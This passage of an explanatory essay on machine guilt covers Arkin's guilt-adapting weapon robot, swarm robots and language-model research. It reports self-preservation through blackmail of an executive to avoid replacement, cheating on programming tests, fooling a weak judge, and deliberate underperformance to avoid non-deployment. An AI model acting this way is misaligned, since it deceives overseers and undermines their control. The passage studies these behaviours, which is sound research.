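Arkin and colleagues intended guilt to follow only from unintended effects. If the governor had predicted the two deaths and accepted them as proportionate, the robot's assessment of itself would have added no guilt for them. This reverses the usual view that a deliberate wrong deserves more guilt than an accident. The design also reduces guilt when the mission is important. On a high-importance mission, the same attack would add only 38.5 points, so two such attacks would leave the helicopter at 77 and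 possibly still armed.

### Restraint without repair

The adaptor registers a wrong and penalizes the robot, but it doesn't make the robot try to repair the harm, which functional guilt also requires. The robot doesn't call for medical help or do anything else for the people it harmed. Arkin and colleagues planned a review stage that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions for later missions, but they had not built it by 2012. An engineer might reasonably call the existing mechanism a circuit breaker, which shuts equipment down after a failure until somebody inspects it.

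Another limitation is that the robot's guilt comes only after the harm. The governor partly makes up for this, but it works through prohibitions and damage estimates, so the robot never chooses a less destructive weapon to avoid guilt. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) similarly proposes an "Ethical Layer" that evaluates a robot's behaviour before it is carried out. Neither check requires guilt, and the adaptor is useful mainly when such a check has failed, because it limits the damage from repeating the same mistake.

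The adaptor can do this only if the robot finds out what happened. In the simulation, ground forces discovered the deaths. If they had not been there and the helicopter had noticed only the damaged building, its guilt would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 instead of 57.75. A robot that operates where nobody can check the results would accumulate less guilt for the same harm. The adaptor responds faster than a review after the mission, but it still relies on people to monitor the robot.

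The adaptor can also disarm a robot when its weapons are needed. If the helicopter reaches its limit and soldiers nearby then come under attack, it can't defend them unless an operator overrides the restriction. An enemy who understood the system could try to disarm the helicopter by hiding civilians near its targets. Arkin and colleagues accept that unforeseen events may disarm the helicopter, but argue that this is better than having no such mechanism.

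### What Arkin's group did next

Arkin's later work moved from weapons to caregiving, and from the robot's own guilt to the emotions of the people around it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the guilt model to compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) then proposed using empathy in a robot to help people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can make a patient's face rigid, which caregivers may mistake for coldness or lack of interest. The robot would learn how the patient felt and convey it to the caregiver, partly through its own movements and position.

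They calculated empathy with the adaptor's formula, a × (β − θ), where a now represents how much the situation calls for empathy. The formula can be reused this easily because little in it is specific to guilt. Whether the number represents guilt or empathy depends on what goes into β and what the robot does with the result.

Pettinati and Arkin (2015), in *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, modelled the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy so that a robot could intervene when the two did not match. Their later *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* added a way to choose between interventions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the group developed a rule-based governor to test whether a robot mediator could help.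 The governor used signs such as voice volume and face tracking to judge whether one person's behaviour threatened the other's dignity.

In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) planned a robot that would consult several ethical theories and use moral emotions to choose between their recommendations. They also wanted the robot to reduce any guilt, shame and frustration that people felt while using it.

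In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues built part of this plan. Their robot watches an older adult practise sorting pills and decides whether to give honest feedback or false encouragement. It bases the decision on survey answers from 100 members of the public or 22 ethics experts, and on whether the person is doing well and seems calm. They left moral emotions as a possible extension.

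The group's more recent work on weapons doesn't use guilt either. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose scoring a weapon before deployment by simulating many versions of a mission. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds it. Letters can record further qualities, such as extra care to reduce harm to civilians. The scores give commanders evidence for deciding whether to use the weapon at all, whereas the adaptor restricted a weapon already in use.

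### From one robot to a swarm

A swarm is a large group of fairly simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without a central controller. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a robot swarm uses guilt, apology or self-punishment. The guilt counter from the evolutionary models is simple enough to run on almost any robot, but those models also take for granted several things that a swarm would have to provide:

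| Requirement | In the evolutionary models | In a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one's own violation | Defection is one of two possible moves | The rule has to refer to things the robot can measure |
| Knowing whom one harmed | The victim is always the partner | The robot has to record which others it affected, and how much |
| Signalling guilt | The partner can observe it, sometimes at a social cost | Messages have to reach the right neighbours, and use power |
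| Making up for the wrong | The agent loses γ points | The robot has to give up energy or time, preferably to its victim |

### Sharing a charging station

Suppose several robots share a station that can charge only one at a time. Each must leave after 20 minutes if another is waiting, and a round trip to the station takes 6 minutes. Robot A stays for 30 minutes while B and C wait in line.

Two turns of 30 minutes provide as much charge as three turns of 20, so each long turn saves A half a trip, or 3 minutes. B and C each wait an extra 10 minutes. If A has a guilt threshold of zero, it could respond as follows:

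1. A checks how long it stayed and whether others were waiting, and its guilt counter rises from 0 to 1.
2. It uses the messages it received to work out that it delayed B and C by 10 minutes each.
3. It tells them that it stayed too long and will shorten its next turn.
4. It leaves early next time, and its counter returns to 0.

If A leaves 10 minutes early, its two turns add up to 40 minutes, so it loses the benefit of staying too long but is no worse off than if it had obeyed the rule both times. In the evolutionary models, guilt has to lower an agent's payoff by slightly more than the agent saves by defecting. Suppose A therefore leaves 12 minutes early. It then has 2 minutes less charge than if it had obeyed, and making up the difference takes 0.6 minutes of travel, since each 20 minutes of charge requires a 6-minute trip.

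A could also punish itself by standing idle for 4 minutes, which would more than cancel the 3 minutes it saved. But B and C would gain nothing, and the swarm would lose another 4 minutes of work, which matters to the owner of a robot fleet. Most of the evolutionary models treat these two responses alike, because the points an agent loses to guilt don't go to anyone else.

Faults make every step harder. If A's clock runs at two thirds of the correct speed, it shows 20 minutes when 30 have passed. The same fault that makes A break the rule then keeps A from detecting the violation. The station could keep a record and send it to A, but the swarm would then depend on a monitor, much as the helicopter depended on ground forces.

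The robot harmed most may also be unable to report it. Suppose B has only enough power to wait 25 minutes. If A leaves on time, B can start charging after 20 minutes and C after 40. If A stays for 30 minutes, B's battery runs out and C starts charging after 30 minutes instead of 40. C, the only other robot still able to send a message, has benefited from the violation. A would have to notice that B had stopped transmitting and work out that B had lost power rather than moved out of range.

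False reports are also a problem. If A wrongly concludes that it overstayed in one turn out of 20, it gives up 12 minutes of charge each time, or 3% of its charging time overall. Raising the guilt threshold helps only at first. The counter falls by only one when A gives up charge, so once it has reached the threshold, every further error makes A give up charge again. A designer could let the counter fall after a run of turns without violations. Arkin and Ulam's version of guilt, which can only rise during a mission, would be a poor fit for a swarm because occasional errors would eventually restrict every robot.

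Even an accurate apology may help the wrong robots. If D and E are behind A the next time it charges, they get the extra 12 minutes instead of B and C. Repair is easier in small groups whose members keep meeting, and stable neighbourhoods also helped guilt survive in the evolutionary simulations. In a large swarm that mixes freely, A would need to find B and C again or give them a credit that other robots would accept.

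The robots also have to be able to trust one another's software. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found in three experiments that it was remarkably easy to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one. They argue that building the first necessarily makes it easier to build the second. In the charging example, somebody would only have to remove the last step to produce a robot that apologises to B and C and then takes a full turn next time. To catch this, the others would have to remember its promise and check whether it left early.

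Guilt may not be worth implementing for a rule this simple, since the station could just switch off after 20 minutes. It would be more useful if breaking the rule were sometimes right. For example, a hospital robot carrying urgent medicine might need 30 minutes of charge to finish its delivery. An automatic cut-off would prevent this, but with a guilt counter the robot could take the extra 10 minutes and give them back later.

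## Do language-model agents have anything that works like guilt?

The evolutionary agents and Arkin's robot each have a number that their designers labelled guilt, but language models don't. A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and so learns how guilty people talk and what they tend to do next. Developers then train it to answer as an assistant, and can give it tools so that it acts as an agent. Any functional guilt in such an agent would have to come from its training.

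To have functional guilt, an agent must register that it did wrong, behave differently afterwards as a result, and try to repair the harm. An apology doesn't establish any of these. Neither does an internal representation of guilt, since a model needs one to write about guilty people. Training can also make an agent behave well without giving it any reaction to its own misconduct.

### Apologising for nothing

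In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. In one prompt, a user complained that the model's last response had been unhelpful and a waste of time. The prompt contained no earlier response, yet Claude replied, "You're right to call that out". The researchers stopped the reply after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), during or just after the next phrase, "if my response didn't", so it may have been about to hedge.

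The complaint alone produced something close to an admission. An agent with guilt would need some evidence that it had done what the user accused it of.

### Finding "guilty" inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They chose 171 emotion words, including "guilty", and did the following for each:

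1. They had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways.
2. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and averaged them, starting from the 50th token of each story.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about this one.
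4. They removed patterns that also explained much of the variation in emotionally neutral conversations.

The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activation that stands for one emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present in any text. To check that the vectors tracked meaning and not just vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

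The "guilty" vector most strongly promotes the words "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". It suppresses "calm", among other words. The vectors also detected emotions that a message implied but didn't name. The test message for guilt came from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party instead of calling her.

The model therefore has a usable concept of guilt, though not necessarily one that separates guilt from shame. The "guilty" vector also promotes the word "shame", and Ortony, Clore and Collins's scheme does not clearly separate the two either. The list of 171 words also includes "ashamed", "remorseful", "regretful", "sorry" and "self-critical". To test whether Miceli and Castelfranchi's rule that guilt requires responsibility holds for the model, researchers could give it pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character could have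 prevented the harm, and compare how strongly the "guilty" and "ashamed" vectors activate.

The birthday example also shows that an active "guilty" vector doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own wrongdoing, since the user forgot the birthday. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. It has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, but neither is reserved for the assistant. A researcher looking for the model's own guilt would have to measure the vector during the model's turn, after it had done something wrong.

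### A record instead of a counter

A guilt counter keeps its value until the agent does something to lower it. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude. Their emotion vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, so the pattern for guilt can fade as soon as the text changes subject.

The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. When characters hid their emotion, the classifier identified it correctly from 15 options 76% of the time. But in ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and did not treat its results as evidence of a lasting state.

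Language models might have a lasting emotional state, but they may not need one. A model can use its attention mechanism to look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could reconstruct the same emotion each time the wrong becomes relevant. This might be enough for guilt to affect later behaviour within a single task. But the guilt would depend on the record of the conversation. An agent that starts a new task without notes from the last one would have no record of the wrong, whereas an evolutionary agent's counter would still be at 1.

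### Changing an emotion to change behaviour

Detecting a vector doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, considers Claude's patterns more substantial than word associations because they seem to help shape decisions, much as anxiety about an exam makes a student revise. It notes that similar patterns for "sad" and "dreary" wouldn't be very interesting on their own, since these words often occur together. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

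The evidence for this comes from steering, in which researchers add an emotion vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test is whether it will blackmail the executive. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version often recognised the test and did not attempt blackmail.

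In another test, Claude has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists happen to contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model can cheat by checking a few entries and then using a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. These are the results when the strength of the steering was 5% of the typical size of the activations:

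| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, a model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Representations of emotion can therefore change what a model does, including whether it breaks rules.

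These results don't establish that guilt has such an effect. In the blackmail study, Sofroniew and colleagues discuss desperation, calm, anger, nervousness, happiness and sadness, but not guilt. We also can't assume that an unpleasant emotion restrains the model, because steering towards desperation increased blackmail, while steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced it.

Nervousness comes closest to anticipated guilt. Without steering, the model usually expressed some ethical concern about blackmail even when it went ahead. When the researchers steered it away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. In one case its reasoning described the threat as "strategic excellence". However, a nervous agent might be worried about getting caught, so the test would need a version in which nobody could find out.

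The model's response after cheating looks more like relief than guilt. In one transcript of the addition task, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and less active once the cheat had passed the tests. It rose again for a while as the model checked its solution, then fell as the model finished. This evidence comes from a single transcript and concerns desperation, so the "guilty" vector could have risen at the same moment.

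A direct test would measure the "guilty" vector just after the model has cheated, then steer the model towards that vector and see whether it tells the user about the shortcut or replaces the shortcut with an honest solution. This would cover all three parts of functional guilt. The test would also need a control in which the model had solved the task honestly, because a model that confessed to cheating in both cases would only be writing like a guilty character.

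The model's wording doesn't reliably show which emotion is at work. It cheated in calm, methodical prose when researchers steered it towards "desperate", but its output included capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat when they steered it away from "calm". Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may only teach it to conceal them. The same could happen with remorse if a developer rewarded a model for sounding sorry.

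### Failure is not wrongdoing

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a more general internal signal. They trained language models in a maze with rewards and punishments, and extracted a vector for each. The punishment vector made the models produce words for failure and negative emotions and refuse requests, even in tasks unrelated to the maze. The reward vector did the opposite. Both representations existed before the maze training, so the training seems to have drawn on something the models had already learned.

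The punishment vector is poorly suited to serve as a guilt penalty because it represents things going badly, which can happen to an agent that has done nothing wrong. An agent can also do wrong and succeed. The refusals are another problem, because if guilt about one task made an agent refuse the next, its owner would lose useful work without helping the person the agent had harmed.

### Training a model not to betray a cooperator

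A developer can train a model to avoid particular wrongs instead of looking for guilt it already has, and there is some need for such training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave language-model agents an explicit moral context in two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. The agents often failed to behave morally, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoffs.

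Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, adapted the moral rewards from their earlier work to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model. They chose a small model because many everyday agents will have to run on individual devices using little compute. The model played an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 points and the cooperator got 0.

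The prompt called the two moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about the game. It stated what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for the move that would earn the most points. The researchers then adjusted the model by reinforcement learning over 1,000 episodes, mainly against a tit-for-tat opponent, and repeated each experiment with five random starting points. They compared four rewards:

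| Reward during training | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| A penalty of 3 for defecting after the opponent had cooperated | To cooperate in general, and almost never to betray a cooperator |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate, so that both players did |
| Its own points, minus the same penalty | To defect about half the time, but avoid betraying a cooperator |

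Without a penalty, defection earns 1 point more than cooperation whatever the opponent does. The penalty is three times that gain, so defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated earns 2 points less than cooperating. If the opponent has just defected, no penalty applies and defection still earns 1 point more. The last row of the table shows the resulting model, which pursues points but avoids defecting against cooperators. Like social guilt in the evolutionary models, the penalty protects only partners who have behaved well.

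Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish behavior. They rewarded it for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. The model became more cooperative, though less so during training than a model trained on moral rewards from the start. In later tests, the two models played similarly. A developer could therefore apply such a penalty to a model that already behaves selfishly.

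### Did the model learn a moral rule?

Tennant and colleagues then gave the models four other two-player games with different payoffs, renamed the moves "action3" and "action4", and used an opponent that moved at random. The models trained only on the penalty still almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. The models trained on total points almost always cooperated, even in a game where this lowered the total. These models seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

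Other tests suggest that some of the learning was shallow. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped the moves they stood for, the models' behaviour changed, because they had learned to associate each name with a particular move. The models also tended to choose between the names in the same pattern when a prompt had no payoffs, especially if it mentioned a game or another player's previous action. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the moral rule had generalised. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the model's choice, not the reasoning behind it.

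Even if the rule had generalised perfectly, it wouldn't be guilt. The penalty stops when training stops, so a trained model loses nothing by betraying a cooperator, and it has no way to make amends. In the tests, the model mostly matched its opponent's previous move, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

After an accidental betrayal, such a model and a tit-for-tat opponent can therefore get stuck taking turns retaliating. An agent with guilt would remember that it had betrayed its opponent first and accept the retaliation. This model can't, because its prompt goes back only one round. A longer history would give it the information, but the developer would also have to reward it for accepting retaliation it deserved.

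*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) removes the penalty from training. It uses formulas from economics to calculate what a selfish player and a moral player would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those choices. This approach is even further from guilt because the model learns from examples of good behaviour and is not trained on the results of bad behaviour, but it may be just as useful for producing cooperation.

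### Confession without punishment

OpenAI has trained models to report their own misconduct. It announced the method in December 2025 as a proof of concept, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025). After a model answers, it writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, assesses whether its own answer did so, and notes any doubts or conflicts. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty.

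*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that confesses to misbehaving keeps any reward the misbehavior earned. The paper compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward.

In the evolutionary models, guilt has to carry a penalty to be credible, so it may seem odd to leave the penalty out. But a penalty would give the model a reason to hide what it did. Suppose a model has cheated and earned 1 point for its answer, and can earn another if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time, and a false denial 50% of the time:

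| | Confess | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps the point it gained by cheating | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| The model loses that point if it confesses or the judge rejects its denial | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

Confessing is the better choice unless there is a penalty, in which case denying is slightly better. The judge can compare the confession with the answer, whereas a victim deciding whether to accept an apology has no such check. A confession can therefore be believable without hurting the model, as long as someone checks it.

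Barak and colleagues expect models to confess honestly mainly because an honest confession is easier to write and check than a convincing lie. In one experiment, models had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and a model learned to fool it by putting the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not it was correct. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions, which the same judge assessed, rose to nearly 100%. Once a confession had pointed out a miscounted sentence, even a weak judge could verify the error.

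Training mostly improved confessions when a model had actually misbehaved. The model became more likely to state that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour, and less likely to say it was unsure. This measure got worse in one test, which gave models a reason to underperform on purpose by stating that a score above 50% would prevent their deployment. Some confessions admitted to wrong answers but not to the motive. A model was also less likely to confess if it had failed through genuine confusion. Similarly, the hospital robot with the outdated map couldn't feel guilty before it learned that it was in the way.

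Of the systems discussed here, a model trained to confess comes closest to registering its own wrongdoing, but the method does not require it to behave better next time. Barak and colleagues state that confessions report misconduct rather than prevent it. A model could cheat, confess accurately and cheat again, like the fakers in the evolutionary models. The difference is that the developer can learn from an honest confession exactly what to fix, and is then responsible for fixing it.

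A confession could become part of something closer to guilt if an agent had to act on it, for example by correcting the miscounted sentences before sending the letter. The developer would have to keep the extra work from acting as a penalty, because if correcting a mistake takes much longer than denying it, the extra work again encourages the model to deny it.

### Guilt as a lever

People can also use guilt to influence an agent that reacts to it. The News International's *AI that feels 'guilty'?* reports a 2026 study in which Northeastern University researchers found they could pressure AI agents into harming their own operation.

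The danger is greatest when criticism alone can make an agent act guilty. Some older designs also have this weakness. In *Noe*, onlookers' anger was enough to produce guilt, and friendly personnel could raise the guilt of Arkin's armed robot by criticising it. Someone posing as friendly could have disarmed the robot even if it had harmed no one.

Making a model less emotional doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude stood by its answers when users objected to them. Steering towards "calm", which had stopped the blackmail, made the model more likely to give way to the user or agree with false claims. Steering away from "calm" reduced this but made its replies harsher.

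The logical definitions suggest a better safeguard, because they require the agent to believe that it did the act and could have avoided the harm. A software agent usually has a log of its actions, so it can check an accusation before it reacts. But the log won't settle every case, because the agent may have caused harm that it couldn't observe. Arkin's helicopter, for example, relied on ground forces to report the civilian deaths it had caused. An agent that dismissed every complaint it couldn't verify would never learn about such harm. The agent could instead pass those complaints to a person and keep working in the meantime.

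People can use a true accusation to manipulate an agent that will do almost anything to make up for a small mistake. Its designer therefore has to limit how it can make amends. An agent that has sent a customer the wrong file might be allowed to apologise, send the right one and tell its owner, but not to delete its records or turn off a security check because the customer demands it.

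## Could guilt replace costly punishment by institutions?

Checking an agent's logs, reviewing complaints it can't verify and limiting how it makes amends all take work by people. The practical argument for guilt is that it should leave people with less of this work. It has four steps:

1. Monitoring and punishing agents uses up resources.
2. Whoever does the punishing bears a cost that others avoid, so too few agents volunteer.
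3. An agent with guilt detects its own wrongs and imposes its own penalty.
4. A group of such agents therefore needs less policing.

Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, makes the weaker suggestion that designers might include guilt in artificial agents to align their behaviour with human expectations, which would benefit society by improving cooperation. That could be true even if institutions had to punish as much as before.

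### What punishment costs

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares two ways of paying for punishment. In peer punishment, players fine free-riders after a game and pay for each fine they impose. In pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund before the game, much as a village might hire a guard.

Their simulations use a public goods game for groups of five. Each player can contribute 1 point, which is tripled and split among the other four. If everyone contributes, each player gains 2 points. A player who also contributes 0.7 points to the punishment fund gains only 1.3, so the fund takes 35% of the benefit of cooperating even when there is nobody to punish.

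Peer punishment has no fixed cost, so it becomes free once everybody contributes, but reaching that point can be expensive. Sigmund and colleagues note that in many experiments with people, punishment increased cooperation but reduced total income. Many early experiments ended after six or ten rounds. With enough rounds, cooperation became common and players had little left to punish, so the early results probably exaggerate the long-run cost.

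*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) measures how punishment affects social welfare in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the guilt models. Social welfare is everyone's total payoff minus whatever the institution spends. When peer punishment took more points from defectors but no more from punishers, welfare usually fell. Institutional punishment produced positive welfare only if each point the institution spent took more than 2 points from a defector.

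Penalties could be too large even when punishment was efficient. When each point spent on punishment took 3 points from a defector, welfare was highest with a penalty of about 1.6 points. Agents then cooperated about 80% of the time. A larger penalty would have produced more cooperation, but the extra cooperation would have been worth less than the points lost to penalties.

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues give a formula for this loss. If the institution spends θ on punishing a defector, and each point it spends takes *a* points from that defector, the loss to the group is:

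θ + aθ = (1 + a)θ

To impose a penalty of 1.6 points at an efficiency of 3, the institution spends 0.53 points, so the group loses 2.13 in total. Three quarters of that loss is the penalty itself, which nobody receives. A real institution can often keep a fine and spend it on something useful, in which case the group would lose only the 0.53 points. These models therefore describe a prison sentence or a forced shutdown better than a fine.

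Rewarding cooperators is another alternative to guilt, and Han, Duong and Perc found that rewards gave positive welfare over a much wider range of conditions than punishment did. If the institution spends 1 point on a reward and the agent receives 1 point, the group as a whole loses nothing. However, the institution needs a budget to keep paying rewards when everyone cooperates, while an institution that punishes would then only have to monitor the agents.

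An institution may not need to intervene all the time, either. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) cites Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), who showed that a decision-maker can guarantee a chosen level of cooperation by making rewards depend on the current make-up of the population. So the first step of the argument is sound, but a fair test would compare guilt with well-designed incentives rather than constant, maximal punishment.

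### Who pays for enforcement?

In the second step, second-order free-riders contribute to the common good but leave the punishing to others. They benefit from punishment without lowering their own payoffs to carry it out, so they do better than punishers and tend to replace them. Defectors can then return because few agents are left to punish them.

Agents could punish second-order free-riders too, but that punishment is also costly, and agents can leave it to others. Second-order free-riders can also be hard to detect. If everybody contributes to the public good, a peer punisher has nobody to fine and looks the same as an agent that would never fine anyone. Pool punishment solves this detection problem because the fund has a record of who paid into it.

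Sigmund and colleagues tested both systems in an evolutionary model where agents nearly always copy higher earners and rarely experiment. These are the long-run shares of punishers in a population of 100:

| | Second-order free-riders go unpunished | Second-order free-riders pay fines too |
|---|---|---|
| Only pool punishment available | 14% | 100% |
| Only peer punishment available | 94% | 94% |
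| Both available | 95%, nearly all peer punishers | 100%, all pool punishers |

Pool punishment is more stable when it also punishes those who don't pay for it, but average income is lower than under peer punishment.

These results depend on agents being able to stay out of the game and earn a modest income alone. When Sigmund and colleagues made participation compulsory, free-riders took over under either system. Unlike a trading program, which can usually decline to trade, a warehouse robot has to share the aisles, so its owner would have to set up enforcement deliberately instead of expecting it to emerge.

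Guilt can still lead to second-order free-riding, even though each agent is penalised only for its own wrongs. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, agents with non-social guilt avoid the payoff loss of checking their partners, and defectors return once these agents have taken over. The non-social agents are effectively second-order free-riders, and unconditional cooperators play a similar role.

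Guilt spreads the burden of enforcement across many agents rather than removing it from the group, and each agent can still gain by leaving enforcement to the others.

### A break-even price for monitoring

The payoffs in the guilt models allow a rough comparison between guilt and central monitoring. The comparison is an illustration based on a simple game, not an estimate for real robots.

Two repentant defectors with a guilt cost (γ) of 1.1 earn 7.9 points each over ten rounds, or 0.79 per round. Two constant cooperators earn 1 point each per round. The difference is 0.21 because each repentant agent loses 1 point (0.1 per round) to mutual defection in the first round and 1.1 points (0.11 per round) to guilt.

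If an institution watched every agent so well that none defected, it would never have to punish anyone and would spend points only on monitoring. Each agent would earn 1 point per round minus its share of that spending. The institution would therefore leave agents better off than guilt does only if monitoring took less than 0.21 points per agent per round.

The threat behind the monitoring needn't be large. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues derive the incentive an institution needs for a given level of cooperation. With 100 agents and the payoffs used here, an incentive of about 1.04 points per game is enough for 90% cooperation. That is just above the 1 point an agent gains by defecting, so the right fine and the right guilt cost are about the same size.

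The social cost of guilt (γₛ) raises the break-even price. Two repentant agents with social guilt each pay it once, so in general the price is:

(b − c + γ + γₛ) / Ω

As before, *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of cooperating, and Ω is the number of rounds. With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds with the same partner | Break-even price with no social cost | Break-even price with a social cost of 0.1 |
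|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

Agents lose little by relying on guilt in a long partnership because they defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game. Over 100 rounds, an institution could match guilt only if it spent almost nothing on monitoring. Over five rounds, it could spend 0.4 points per agent per round and still do better than guilt.

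The comparison assumes that every agent has guilt and keeps it. If agents can change strategy, unemotional defectors dominate about 30% of the time at this guilt cost, and the average payoff is about 0.57 points per round instead of 0.79. An institution that could prevent all defection would then be worth up to 0.43 points per agent per round, twice the earlier figure.

These guilty agents always start by defecting. An agent that anticipated guilt and never defected would earn the full point per round, and so would an agent programmed to cooperate. A company that controls every robot in its warehouse has little need for either guilt or punishment. Comparing guilt with punishment matters when agents with different owners interact, which is also when owners have the most reason to tamper with their agents' guilt.

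### Owners can turn guilt off

An owner may not want an agent that gives up money or time after every wrong. Hintze and Adami studied what happens when people control how cooperative the machines around them are in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024). The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, according to a Michigan State University news article, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026).

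The model is an evolutionary simulation with no human participants and no guilt. Simulated players take part in a public goods game in groups of five, where artificial agents replace some of each player's four neighbours. Each contribution of 1 point grows by a factor *r* before the whole group shares it. Hintze and Adami compared three policies:

- The agents always cooperate.
- Each player sets how often the agents around it cooperate.
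- The agents copy the player's own tendency to cooperate.

Under the second policy, players defect but set their agents to cooperate, because an agent's contribution doesn't come out of the player's score. If *r* is 3, each one-point contribution returns 3/5 = 0.6 points to every member of the group. A player therefore loses 0.4 points overall by contributing, but gains 0.6 points when an agent contributes.

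In the simulation, therefore, owners left cooperation on because somebody else bore the loss. If the player also had to cover the agent's contribution, each contribution would lose the player 0.4 points, and the player would do better by setting the agent to defect. Owners would have the same incentive to switch off guilt whenever they had to cover their agent's amends.

Compulsory cooperation didn't solve the problem. It made the agents behave well, but the players still became cooperative only when *r* reached about 5, the same as without any agents. Copying worked better. If a fraction ρ of a player's neighbours copy the player, cooperation pays when:

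r ≥ 5 / (4ρ + 1)

When half the neighbours copy, the threshold falls from 5 to about 1.7. Selfishness becomes unprofitable because a player who defects faces defecting neighbours. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their agents copy perfectly, which real agents could not do, but the result resembles the earlier finding that guilt survives in a well-mixed population only if it depends on the partner.

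This suggests a reply to the objection. An owner may keep guilt switched on if other agents refuse to cooperate without it. The ten-round payoffs against a partner with social guilt, leaving out the social cost, show when this works:

| What the owner does | The agent's total |
|---|---|
| Leaves guilt on | 7.9 |
| Switches guilt off openly | 0 |
| Switches off the penalty but still displays guilt | 18 |

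An owner who openly removes an agent's guilt loses 7.9 points, but an owner who removes only the penalty, so that the agent still displays guilt, gains 10.1. Partners can therefore deter owners from disabling guilt only if they can tell real guilt from a display.

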